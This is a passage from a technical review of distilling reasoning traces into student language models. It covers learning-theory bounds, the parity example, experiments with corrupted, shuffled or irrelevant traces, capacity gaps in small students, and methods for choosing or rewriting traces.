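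Two later papers found the best possible bound for traces. Hanneke and colleagues' bound contains an extra factor that can be exponentially larger than *d*. Li removed it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), showing that a student can learn to reproduce entire traces from on the order of (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε examples, the same as for a single step. But Li's method is far too slow to run, because for each new question it has to compare all the traces that the family could produce. An ordinary student, which simply fits its training traces, can still need the extra factor of log *T*.

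In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (November 2026), Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser reached the same bound with a much simpler method. Bagging means training several students on random resamples of the same data and letting them vote, in this case on every token. Most of the students are right at any given step, although different ones may be wrong at different steps, so the vote can get a whole trace right when no single student would. The method uses log₂(2*T*/δ) students, rounded up, where *T* is the length of the trace in tokens and δ is the chance of failure. For a trace of 6,000 tokens and a 5% chance of failure, that is 18 students. The group can then write traces for new questions, and a single student can learn from those. With a vocabulary of more than two tokens, the bound is optimal only up to a factor of the logarithm of the vocabulary's size.

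In practice, going from *T* to log *T* matters most. When *T* is 6,000, its natural logarithm is about 9, so removing the logarithmic factor saves far less than the factor of 6,000 that traces can save in the worst case.

### How much a single trace rules out

Bounds that depend on *T* and *d* don't capture the full benefit of traces. For a finite family of functions, Joshi and colleagues' basic bound is the logarithm of the number of functions divided by ε, whether the student sees traces or only answers, even though traces contain more information. In *CoT Information* (2025), Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty measured how much more by considering how often a wrong rule would produce a visible mistake.

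Take two rules, *h*₁ and *h*₂, each of which produces a trace and an answer for every question. The CoT information between them is

$$I(h_1, h_2) = -\ln \Pr_x\left[\,h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ give the same trace and the same answer to } x\,\right]$$

This quantity is close to zero if the rules match on nearly every question, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they match on half. For a target error rate ε, *I*(ε) is the smallest value of this quantity between the right rule and any rule that gets more than a fraction ε of questions wrong.

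Suppose the student keeps every rule that agrees with all its examples. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$, and with all *n* examples with probability at most $e^{-nI(\varepsilon)}$. If there are |*H*| rules in total, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |*H*| times this. Requiring that chance to be no more than δ gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

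For final answers alone, the usual bound has ε in place of *I*(ε).

Suppose there are 2^20 candidate rules, about a million. Each wrong rule differs from the right one in its final answer on 1% of questions, and in its trace or answer on half of them. Without the confidence term ln(1/δ), the student needs about ln(2^20)/0.01 = 1,386 final answers, but only ln(2^20)/ln 2 = 20 traces. Each trace halves the number of remaining rules, and 20 halvings reduce a million to one. Adding the term for 99% confidence raises the totals to about 1,847 answers and 27 traces.

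The saving is this large because the wrong rules nearly always give the right answer. If each of them gave a wrong answer on half of all questions, 20 answers would work as well as 20 traces. Traces should therefore save the most examples when a flawed method usually reaches the right answer, as it may on a yes/no question or when a model is already within a few points of perfect accuracy.

A trace unrelated to how the answer comes about does not reduce the number of examples a student needs, while a trace that states the entire rule reduces it to one. In this setting *I*(ε) is never smaller than ε, so traces cannot increase that number.

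Altabaa and colleagues checked the formula in two simulations. The first used small automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few internal states, and then accept or reject the string. The trace was the list of states the machine visited. With strings of ten symbols, the formula predicted that traces would reduce the number of examples about 600-fold, and the measured reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. The second simulation used a generator that computes each new bit from a weighted sum of the previous eight bits, for 16 steps. The formula predicted about a sixfold reduction, and the measured reduction was about fivefold. The predictions agree well with the results, but the reductions in the two toy tasks differ by a factor of about 100, so we can't infer much from either one about the gain on real problems.

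Unlike real students, the simulated ones could check every candidate rule and discard those that didn't fit the data. A neural network has far too many possible settings to check them all, so training has to find a good one by small adjustments.

### Training on answers can fail even when they contain enough information

The standard example is parity. The input is a string of bits, and the teacher has a secret list of positions in it. The answer is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. Suppose the input is 10110100 and the secret positions are 1, 4, 6 and 7. The bits there are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the number of ones is odd and the answer is 1.

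For a 32-bit input with 16 secret positions, there are 601,080,390 possible lists of positions. Any two lists give different answers on exactly half of all inputs, so each answer rules out about half of the wrong lists. By the calculation above, about 29 answers should be enough to find the right list, before allowing for confidence. Each answer is a linear equation in 32 unknowns, so Gaussian elimination, the method taught at school for solving such equations, can find the list quickly. It needs only a number of examples proportional to the number of bits, as Kim and Suzuki note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024).

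But neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss. To see why this fails, write the bits and the answer as +1 and −1, so that the right answer *p*(*x*) is the product of the bits in the secret positions. Let *f*(*x*) now stand for the network's output and ∇*f*(*x*) for how that output changes with the parameters. With squared error as the loss, the gradient averaged over all inputs is

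$$\nabla L = -2\,\mathbb{E}[\,p(x)\,\nabla f(x)\,] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\,f(x)\,\nabla f(x)\,]$$

Only the first term depends on the secret list. Since two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, they are uncorrelated, and a fixed function cannot have a strong correlation with many uncorrelated functions at once. Over all the possible lists, the squared correlations obey

$$\sum_p \left\| \mathbb{E}[\,p(x)\,\nabla f(x)\,] \right\|^2 \leq \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

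This total is divided among 601,080,390 lists, so the part of the gradient that carries information about the secret is typically at most 1/24,500 the size of ∇*f* itself. With 256 bits and 128 secret positions, the fraction is about 10⁻³⁸. Small errors in computing the gradient then hide that part completely, so training gets almost no information about the secret.

Partial results make the calculation easier to learn. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) splits it into a tree in which each step depends on only two earlier bits. In the eight-bit example, the first step gives the parity of positions 1 and 4, which is 0, and the second gives the parity of positions 6 and 7, which is 1. The last step combines these two results into the final answer, 1.

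For a 32-bit input, the first step depends on one of only 496 possible pairs of positions. The same inequality now allows a typical signal of up to about 1/22 of the size of ∇*f*, which is easy to detect in training. Later steps can also use the partial results, but the number of possible pairs never exceeds about 1,000. The student can learn all the steps at once because, during training, each step follows the correct earlier results. This is called teacher forcing, and supervised fine-tuning on traces also uses it.

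Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, can learn parity when given the partial results, with a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Without the partial results, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on the 32-bit task. It learned the task easily when given the partial results, but learned nothing from answers alone in more than two million updates.

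Kim and Suzuki proved that a small transformer with a single layer can learn parity from partial results in one update. A fixed part of the network makes this easier by turning the average of two ±1 bits into their parity, so the model only has to learn which two positions to combine. They also studied training without teacher forcing, where the model continues from its own partial results, including any wrong ones. It could still learn in a logarithmic number of updates, but it needed extra data to check its intermediate steps.

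The negative result is also limited to methods that use an approximate gradient averaged over the data. According to Wies and colleagues, earlier work by Abbe and others showed that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after small batches, can learn parity efficiently from a specially constructed starting point. No one would start a real model that way, but it means that the obstacle does not apply to neural networks in general.

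Parity is a simple example of a wider problem. Wies and colleagues proved that a network can learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, if the training data includes suitable intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient method to learn from final answers alone, unlike parity, which Gaussian elimination can learn that way.

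Joshi and colleagues describe a related model that Eran Malach proposed in 2023. In his model, each step of the trace has its own function, and the student uses the visible steps to learn each function separately. Even functions that only compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold can carry out any computation when enough of them are chained together. However, the number of examples needed grows linearly with *T*, because the student has *T* separate functions to learn.

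Joshi and colleagues used one threshold function for all the steps, which avoids that growth. With traces, finding its weights is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently. With only the answers, no efficient method exists under the same kind of cryptographic assumption, even though the number of answers needed is modest. They also constructed a family of generators that can imitate any computer program. The number of traces needed depends mainly on the program's length rather than its running time, and training takes polynomial time. In principle, a small number of answers could also identify a short program, but the search would be infeasible. They consider this gap in computation perhaps the biggest advantage of training on traces.

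It also fits the previous section's large gain on the bracket-closing task, where each step depends on a short record of which brackets are still open. A single judgement, such as which of four everyday facts is true, has no such series of dependent steps to break up.

### Writing steps allows more computation

Intermediate steps also help when the trained model is used, because they let it do more computation in sequence. A transformer passes every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a result can depend only on results from lower layers. A model with 50 layers that answers immediately therefore has 50 stages of computation, however hard the question is. If it writes a token first, that token enters at the bottom of the stack, and the calculation can go through all the layers again. With 1,000 written tokens, a chain of dependent operations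 can pass through up to 50,000 layers, although only the written tokens carry information from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

Some calculations gain little from intermediate steps. A network can add 1,000 numbers in 10 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Other calculations seem to have no such shortcut. To run a program in which every instruction depends on the result of the last one, a model generally has to go through the instructions in order. If there are more instructions than its layers can handle, training on final answers can't teach it to run such programs reliably in a single pass, no matter how many answers the training data includes.

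Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that transformers of a fixed size can solve basic arithmetic tasks by writing out steps, but not by giving the answer directly. Kim and Suzuki explain that feeding the output back in increases the model's effective depth. In the same year as the proof, Merrill and Sabharwal studied how the number of steps a transformer writes affects the range of problems it can solve. According to Altabaa and colleagues' bagging paper, this line of work shows that the extra serial computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

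These results show what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, not that training would find that setting. In parity with 16 secret positions, for example, combining the bits in pairs takes only four rounds, so a transformer of ordinary depth should have enough layers to finish the calculation before it answers. It still doesn't learn to do this when trained only on answers.

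A model gets this extra computation whenever it writes useful steps, whether it learned to do so from a teacher, learned through reinforcement learning, or was prompted to. Losing this computation probably explains much of the damage from training on bare answers, which makes a capable student stop writing steps. The extra computation can't explain gains that remain when the student answers briefly, as in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, and those gains more likely come from the better information in the training data and the easier learning problem.

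### What the proofs assume

Nearly all the positive results assume that the traces are correct and that the student can represent the procedure behind them. Real distillation often violates both assumptions.

Filtering traces by their final answers lets some wrong steps through. In the example with a million rules, a single wrong step in one trace would make the student discard the right rule. Actual training is less sensitive to such errors because it adjusts parameters to make the whole collection of traces likely, so one bad example has little effect. But the exact numbers from the theorems no longer apply.

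A student that cannot represent the procedure may be better off without the traces. Altabaa and colleagues describe an extreme case in which at least one rule available to the student gets every final answer right, but no available rule can reproduce a single trace. The student then cannot use the traces to choose between rules, because every rule fails on all of them, though it could have found a good rule from the answers alone. The poor results of very small students on some kinds of traces may be a milder version of this problem.

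Long traces also give errors more chances to build up. During training, the student predicts each token from a correct beginning, but at test time it has to continue from its own text. Wies and colleagues proved that the error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates on the individual steps. With 15 steps and an error rate of 0.1% on each, that is at most 1.5%. With 6,000 steps at the same rate, the sum is 600%, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Real students do much better than this bound suggests, partly because a different word is usually harmless and because a long trace can include corrections. The theory accounts for neither, since it allows only one correct trace per question. Hanneke and colleagues leave the case of several correct outputs, such as different proofs of the same theorem, as an open problem.

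The theory also leaves out earlier training. A real student has already read a huge amount of text, including many worked solutions, so it does not treat all the possible rules as equally plausible. As a rough illustration, if earlier training had narrowed the 2^20 rules in the million-rule example to 2^5, five traces would be enough instead of 20. Such narrowing would fit the finding that about 1,000 traces greatly improve a Qwen model on competition mathematics, but the theory provides no way to measure how much earlier training had narrowed the choice.

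The theorems also compare two kinds of imitation, so they have little bearing on a student that checks its own attempts against final answers. Altabaa and colleagues' bagging paper cites a 2025 proof by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that reinforcement learning with feedback only on the outcome needs at most polynomially more data than with feedback on every step. A polynomial factor can still mean a lot more data, but the result is consistent with what DeepSeek and Mistral achieved through reinforcement learning.

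The advantage of traces over written solutions, which also contain steps, is harder to explain. Most of Boizard and colleagues' students did much better at open-ended mathematics with traces than with ordinary replies. For parity, by contrast, a tidy list of partial results is all the student needs, and adding second thoughts and dead ends would only make the text longer. One possible explanation is that some steps in a tidy solution are large. A solution may begin with a clever substitution that took the teacher many tries to find, and a student that sees only the substitution has to learn to guess it in one attempt. In the theory's terms, most of the teacher's steps would then still be hidden.

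## Which features of a trace help a student learn

Students can learn from traces that contain many mistakes. Wrong numbers, and even wrong final answers, reduce the benefit modestly, while shuffling the steps removes most of it. The best traces also depend on the student. Small models often learn more from short solutions, or from text close to their own writing, than from the long traces of the strongest available teacher.

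### Wrong content and disordered steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 traces in which the open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview had solved a mathematics problem correctly. They damaged the traces and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged set. Some versions changed the content of the steps but kept their order. For the others, a second model split each trace into steps wherever QwQ had backtracked or checked its work, and the researchers shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. These versions kept the written solution that followed each trace.

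| Training data | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 13.3% | 49.5% |
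| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 10.0% | 44.5% |

(The paper's own table gives 56.7% as the average before training, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%.)

Shuffling the steps removed most of the student's gain, although every step was still present and about the right problem. More than 92% of replies from the student trained on shuffled steps opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained on replaced steps would announce a "Case 2" without a Case 1. Writing long replies full of second thoughts was also not enough to improve a student's results. The student trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average was 53.5%, slightly lower than before training.

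The student trained on the version with every step deleted had only QwQ's tidy solutions to learn from, and it scored about five points lower than before training. This result bears on the previous section's question of why traces teach more than written solutions. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that students need examples of handling errors and dead ends.

The claim that content hardly matters needs qualification. Training on correct traces raised the average score by about 12 points, and using traces with wrong answers instead reduced that gain by 3.2 points, or roughly a quarter. But three of AIME 2024's 30 problems account for 2.5 of those 3.2 points, so the true loss could be close to zero or quite a bit larger.

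Students can average out random errors, which explains the digit results. Suppose a program replaces each digit with a random one 70% of the time. The random digit sometimes matches the original, so the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A student that learns these frequencies will still give the right digit the highest probability. When the program replaces every digit, all ten become equally likely, and the score collapses. This experiment provides little evidence about the effect of consistent errors.

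In October 2026, Yu, Liang and colleagues published a larger test of wrong answers, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. They then trained students from the Qwen and Llama families on one set or the other. On mathematics benchmarks, the students trained only on wrong solutions improved 94.7% as much as those trained on correct ones.

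Yu and colleagues also tested two of the students on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these before training, 36.4% after training on correct solutions and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. They also trained students on a few hundred problems that those students could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and the students still improved on other benchmarks. They argue for what they call the behavioural hypothesis, that distillation mainly teaches a way of working. This fits the suggestion in *s1* and *LIMO* that traces mostly draw out what a Qwen model can already do.

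Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The teacher's reasoning mode was switched off, so its output was closer to a long written solution than to a trace like R1's. Wrong solutions also come disproportionately from hard problems, which may be better training material and so offset some of the harm from the errors. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing traces from DeepSeek-R1 and found that students learned the most per example from difficult questions.

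A trace that reaches the correct answer may still not be useful to a student. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two pipelines that were identical except that one gave the teacher model the correct answer before it wrote its reasoning. Students trained on that teacher's traces scored 16.2 points lower on MATH500. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the known answer early and then justified it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss. Filtering by final answer can't remove these traces, because they all end correctly. Magister and colleagues also gave their teacher model the answers, so the practice goes back to at least 2022.

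Together, these experiments suggest that each step in a trace should follow from what came before it. A wrong number usually leaves that connection in place, but shuffling the steps or starting from the answer breaks it.

### Traces from unrelated problems

Some experiments go further and pair each problem with a trace for a different one. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. They listed each square the algorithm considered and its estimated distance to the goal. One model learned from solutions alone, one from solutions with the matching traces, and one from solutions with traces for other mazes. Each trained on 500,000 examples, with mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm. The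 table gives the share of new mazes each model solved.

| Test mazes | Solutions only | Matching traces | Traces for other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Depth-first search | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Drunkard's walk (caves with loops) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The irrelevant traces worked as well as the relevant ones and far better than no traces. In a smaller experiment that mixed matching and mismatched traces, accuracy fell when a few were mismatched, then rose again as mismatched traces became the majority. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than meaning. A model can learn to ignore traces that never help but may be misled by ones that help only sometimes.

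It is unclear why irrelevant traces help at all. They may teach the model general facts about grids, such as which squares are neighbours, or give it more computation before it outputs a path. The task is also unusual because its answer is a list of moves, so a model that writes out the path is already working step by step.

Arithmetic problems with a single number as the answer gave a different result from the mazes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated word problems, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees. Its models were also trained from scratch, on problems of up to 15 operations. A model trained with traces from other problems still solved 82% of new problems from the same range, but nearly all of its correct answers were on short problems. At 15 operations it solved 20%, against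 99% for the model trained with matching traces. At 20 operations it solved 17% against 83%, and a program that always answers zero gets about 15%.

Irrelevant traces did not help on problems that needed many dependent steps. Two of the researchers, Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati, also worked on the maze study, so rivalry between groups favouring different conclusions is unlikely to explain the difference.

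Slightly garbled traces worked much better. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled 10% of the tokens in the trace sentences, the model solved 60.1% of 23-operation problems, about the same as the 58.0% with clean traces. It did so even though none of its own traces passed an automatic check. With 30% shuffled, it solved 27.8%. This resembles the digit experiment, in which students still learned despite random damage as long as the correct version remained the most common.

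### What students take from the teacher

There is good evidence that students learn the teacher's reasoning in the sense that they learn to build each step on the last. Traces with all the same steps and mannerisms but no order did not work, and irrelevant traces failed on long arithmetic problems. These experiments offer much less support for the idea that students absorb the teacher's facts and calculations, at least in mathematics that the student can already partly do. For a skill that the student lacks, such as the bracket-closing task, traces with a consistently wrong method would presumably teach the wrong method, but the mathematics experiments did not test that case.

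Students trained only on valid traces do not reliably produce valid reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model this way, and on the hardest problems 31.6% of its correct answers still came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

The traces that train a student best can be hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models to answer questions about overlapping events, using DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or short traces built from rules. The students trained on R1's own traces were the most accurate. But when 100 participants each rated one kind of trace, they found R1's the hardest to interpret and rated the mental effort 4.59 out of 5.

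*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, November 2026) looks for the learned behaviour inside the student's parameters. The researchers made series of teachers by blending the parameters of a reasoning model with those of an ordinary model from the same family, in proportions from 0% to 100%. At some point in each series, the teacher abruptly stopped writing a trace. The researchers trained three students, each with about a billion parameters or fewer, on solutions from every blend. Training changed each student only through an adapter, a small add-on that could alter each layer in just 16 directions. Adapters trained on solutions from teachers that still wrote traces shared five to eight of these directions.

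Removing the shared directions largely stopped the behaviour. Words such as "wait" fell to between 0.2% and 10% of their earlier frequency, and the average reply on MATH500 problems shrank from 4,820 tokens to 1,075. Average accuracy rose from 13.9% to 24.7%, still below the 26.9% the students had scored before any training. Adding the directions at double strength to a student that had learned short answers brought the hesitant phrases back, but the student rarely finished a solution.

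The habit of long, hesitant writing is distinct from skill, and can apparently make up only a small part of what a student learns. But training on traces had made these students worse at mathematics, so there was little transferred skill to find. For some teacher–student pairs, removing random directions from the adapter worked almost as well. The result may not hold for larger students or for training that changes all the parameters.

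### Long traces and small students

Students this small often learn poorly from long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues called this the small model learnability gap in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), and others call it the capacity gap. They trained ten instruction-tuned students on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The first two columns of scores below compare training on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short step-by-step solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The last two compare training on solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters with training on solutions from one with 3 billion. Each score is an average over five mathematics benchmarks.

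| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did worse with long traces than with short ones. Long traces worked better for students with 7 billion or more, by almost 14 points at the largest size. The four Llama students followed the same pattern. Teacher size mattered less, and only the two smallest Qwen students did better with the small teacher. The gap was narrower for a student that had specialised in mathematics, which suggests that a student's background knowledge matters as well as its size.

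These results seem to conflict with those of Boizard and colleagues, whose 1.5-billion-parameter student gained almost 20 points on open-ended mathematics from training on traces. The studies differ in several ways, most obviously in the amount of data (1.3 million examples against 7,500). Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that training on a small set of long traces can make a student much worse, and that more data fully repairs the damage only in larger students.

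Kajitsuka and colleagues re-examined the capacity gap in April 2026. When they replicated this experiment, most of the students performed worse after distillation than before, so the table above mostly compares how much distillation harmed them. Kajitsuka and colleagues also object that Li, Yue and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved. This isolates the effect of writing style, but it discards the problems that only the stronger teacher can solve, which are a large part of that teacher's value in practice.

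Kajitsuka and colleagues then used the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles, where distillation usually helps, and included every correct solution from each teacher. They counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students and its advantage shrank or reversed as students grew. When they compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, eight of 11 tasks showed the gap. When they compared short solutions with long traces, only two of ten did. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's students. These were mostly single runs on small test sets, but repeating four of the tasks with three runs each did not change the conclusions.

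They advise checking first that distillation improves the student at all, then preferring the stronger teacher if the difference between teachers is large. That seems right for choosing between two teachers for a new task. The capacity gap is real, but it depends on the task and the amount of data, and 3 billion parameters is not a fixed boundary.

### Mixing long and short examples

Li, Yue and colleagues proposed training small students on a mixture of one part long traces to four parts short solutions. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 with the mixture, compared with 40.3 for only long traces and 43.4 for only short solutions. Kajitsuka and colleagues report that one strategy for closing the capacity gap, probably this one, looked effective largely because its training settings made fewer updates to the student. The original student outperformed most of its distilled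 versions, so changing it less would have helped regardless of the training data.

*NaturalThoughts* uses mixing for a different purpose, to save computation when the student answers. Li, Emad and colleagues drew questions from a pool of 2.8 million covering science, law, history and other fields, and collected R1's traces for them. They labelled a question as hard if R1's answer differed from that of Llama-3.3-70B, which does not write long traces. They trained the student on full traces for hard questions and only on R1's condensed replies for the rest. The student could then adjust the length of its reasoning to the question, and it balanced accuracy and computation better than students trained on one format.

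*NaturalThoughts* also found that adding more traces kept improving the students, up to 500,000 examples, even when the researchers chose the traces at random. This conflicts with the idea from *s1* and *LIMO* that about a thousand good examples are enough. It also seems to conflict with another result from Yu and colleagues. Their students did as well with 500 problems and up to 128 solutions to each as with 16,000 problems and up to four solutions to each. But Yu and colleagues kept the total number of solutions roughly constant and trained only on mathematics, while *NaturalThoughts* added examples and tested a broader range of subjects. A student may be able to learn a way of working from a few problems but need many more to learn how to use it in different fields.

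A reasoning model can also learn to depend less on its own long traces. Silvestri and Cetin trained Qwen3-4B to give, from only the beginning of a trace, the answer it would have reached after the complete trace. With a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 54.7% to 86.3%. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy fell by about a point on GSM8K and from 34.2% to 24.2% on a harder set of mathematics problems, so the later parts of long traces matter when the problems are difficult.

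### Choosing traces to suit the student

Mixing treats all the long traces alike. Several methods instead score each trace using the probabilities that a particular student assigns to its tokens. If the student assigns probability *p* to a token, the token's surprisal is −log *p*. A student can learn little from a trace with low surprisal throughout, but a trace with very high surprisal may be too unlike the student's own output for it to learn from.

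*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) combines surprisal with rank, the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{rank}}{\text{surprisal}}$$

A lower ratio of rank to surprisal is better. If a token is the student's first choice with a probability of 90%, its rank is 1 and its surprisal is about 0.105, so the ratio is 9.5. A second choice with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of 3.0 and a ratio of 0.67. A 200th choice with a probability of 0.1% has a surprisal of 6.9 and a ratio of 29. The ratio is therefore lowest for tokens that the student would not usually write but that are near the top of its list. A score for the whole trace combines rank and surprisal over its tokens.

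Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, widen the choice of traces by blending a reasoning model with an ordinary one, as Kim and colleagues later did, and having five blends solve every training problem. They discard wrong answers, then use a score to choose a solution for each problem. Like the ratio, the score rewards surprisal but penalises text too far from what the student would write. In preliminary tests on MATH500, students with 3 billion parameters usually learned most from an intermediate blend. Both original teachers came from the Qwen2.5-32B family and had similar background knowledge, so their style of reasoning is more likely to have caused the difference. Kim and colleagues' smaller students, however, did best with teachers at or near the short-answer end of the range.

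Lan and colleagues also measured the gradients, the changes that one round of training would make to the student's parameters. In one part of the attention layers, long traces increased the size of the gradient from 2.08 to 3.36 for a student with 7 billion parameters, but only from 1.60 to 1.68 for one with 1.5 billion. In the larger student, the changes were also concentrated in fewer directions. The researchers take this to mean that larger students are better able to turn a long trace into a coherent update. That is plausible, but a gradient measurement alone does not show what a student has learned.

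### Rewriting traces

*Beyond the Answer* introduces a method called REDIST, which starts from the student's own drafts. Each question comes with documents that contain the necessary facts. The student makes four attempts, and a rewriting model edits the best one. If the draft reached the right answer, the rewriter removes unsupported claims and spells out missing links. If not, the rewriter also receives the correct answer and repairs the argument. An untrained copy of the student then reads the original draft and the edited versions. The method keeps the version that leads the copy to give the correct answer the highest probability, provided the copy also answers correctly.

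The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The other two benchmarks are similar but were not used in training.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Final answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% |
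| Traces chosen by rank and surprisal | 56.8% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| REDIST | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% |

Training on final answers nearly matched REDIST on MuSiQue, the benchmark that supplied the training questions, but slightly lowered scores on the other two. Testing on MuSiQue alone would therefore not have shown most of the value of the traces. The rank-and-surprisal ratio also did well here, especially for a method that rewrites nothing. Part of REDIST's lead may come from its training recipe, which gives extra weight to the tokens of the final answer.

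REDIST's repair step shows the rewriter the correct answer, as did the pipeline that lowered students' MATH500 scores by 16.2 points. But REDIST requires the rewriter to support each link in the reasoning with the documents, which may prevent it from just asserting the answer. Multi-hop questions also have shorter arguments than competition mathematics, so the rewriter has fewer steps to skip.

### A student's family style

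*TraceForge* (October 2026), by the independent researcher Yan Wang, keeps the teacher's answer but replaces its entire trace. A Qwen model, the generator, learned from 10,000 conversations to take a question and its answer and write the trace that Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's strongest model, would have written. A second model, the critic, learned to tell real Qwen traces from generated ones. The two then trained against each other for five rounds, and the critic chose the best of four candidate traces for each example.

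The test used 5,000 examples from a public collection of coding work by Fable 5, an Anthropic model. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base learned from Fable 5's traces and answers. Another learned from the same answers paired with generated traces in the Qwen style. The second copy scored 3.7 points higher on HumanEval+ and 7.1 points higher on MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks. Wang suspects that students learn more easily from a familiar style.

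The results during training are less tidy:

| Training steps | HumanEval+, Fable 5's traces | HumanEval+, Qwen-style traces | MBPP+, Fable 5's traces | MBPP+, Qwen-style traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 52.4% | 58.5% | 42.9% | 53.4% |
| 600 | 66.5% | 56.1% | 52.1% | 56.3% |
| 900 | 61.6% | 66.5% | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| 1,200 | 33.5% | 67.1% | 43.7% | 58.2% |
| 1,600 | 64.6% | 68.3% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

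The student trained on Fable 5's traces lost 28 points on HumanEval+ between steps 900 and 1,200 and then gained 31. Wang repeated that evaluation and got the same low score, so the training itself was unstable. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the final lead of 3.7 points is six problems. Comparing each student's best checkpoint instead of its last reduces the lead to about two points on both benchmarks. The consistent advantage on MBPP+ is better evidence, but each setting was trained only once, and with swings this large a second run could easily give a different margin.

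It is also somewhat unclear what the Qwen-style traces replaced. *TraceForge* treats the public traces as Fable 5's real reasoning, but it also says that the strongest models now return at most a short summary. If the public collection contains summaries, the generated traces were compared with a weaker baseline. The paper also advertises a service that supplies traces of this kind.

Familiar style cannot be the whole explanation, and the quality of the teacher's answers evidently mattered too. A third student learned from Qwen3.8-Max's own traces and answers, which are in the family style by definition, but it finished at only 47.0% on HumanEval+ and 24.6% on MBPP+, and its outputs increasingly fell into loops.

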